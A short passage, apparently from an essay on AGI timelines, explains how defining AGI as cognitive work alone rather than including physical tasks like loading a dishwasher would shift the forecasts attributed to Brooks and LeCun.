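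If they are wrong, and machines can do people's cognitive work without first acquiring an animal's skills, the biggest obstacle to AGI disappears under a definition limited to cognitive work. Brooks's date would then move earlier by much more than LeCun's. Under a definition that includes loading the dishwasher, the date would still depend on how fast robotics progresses.
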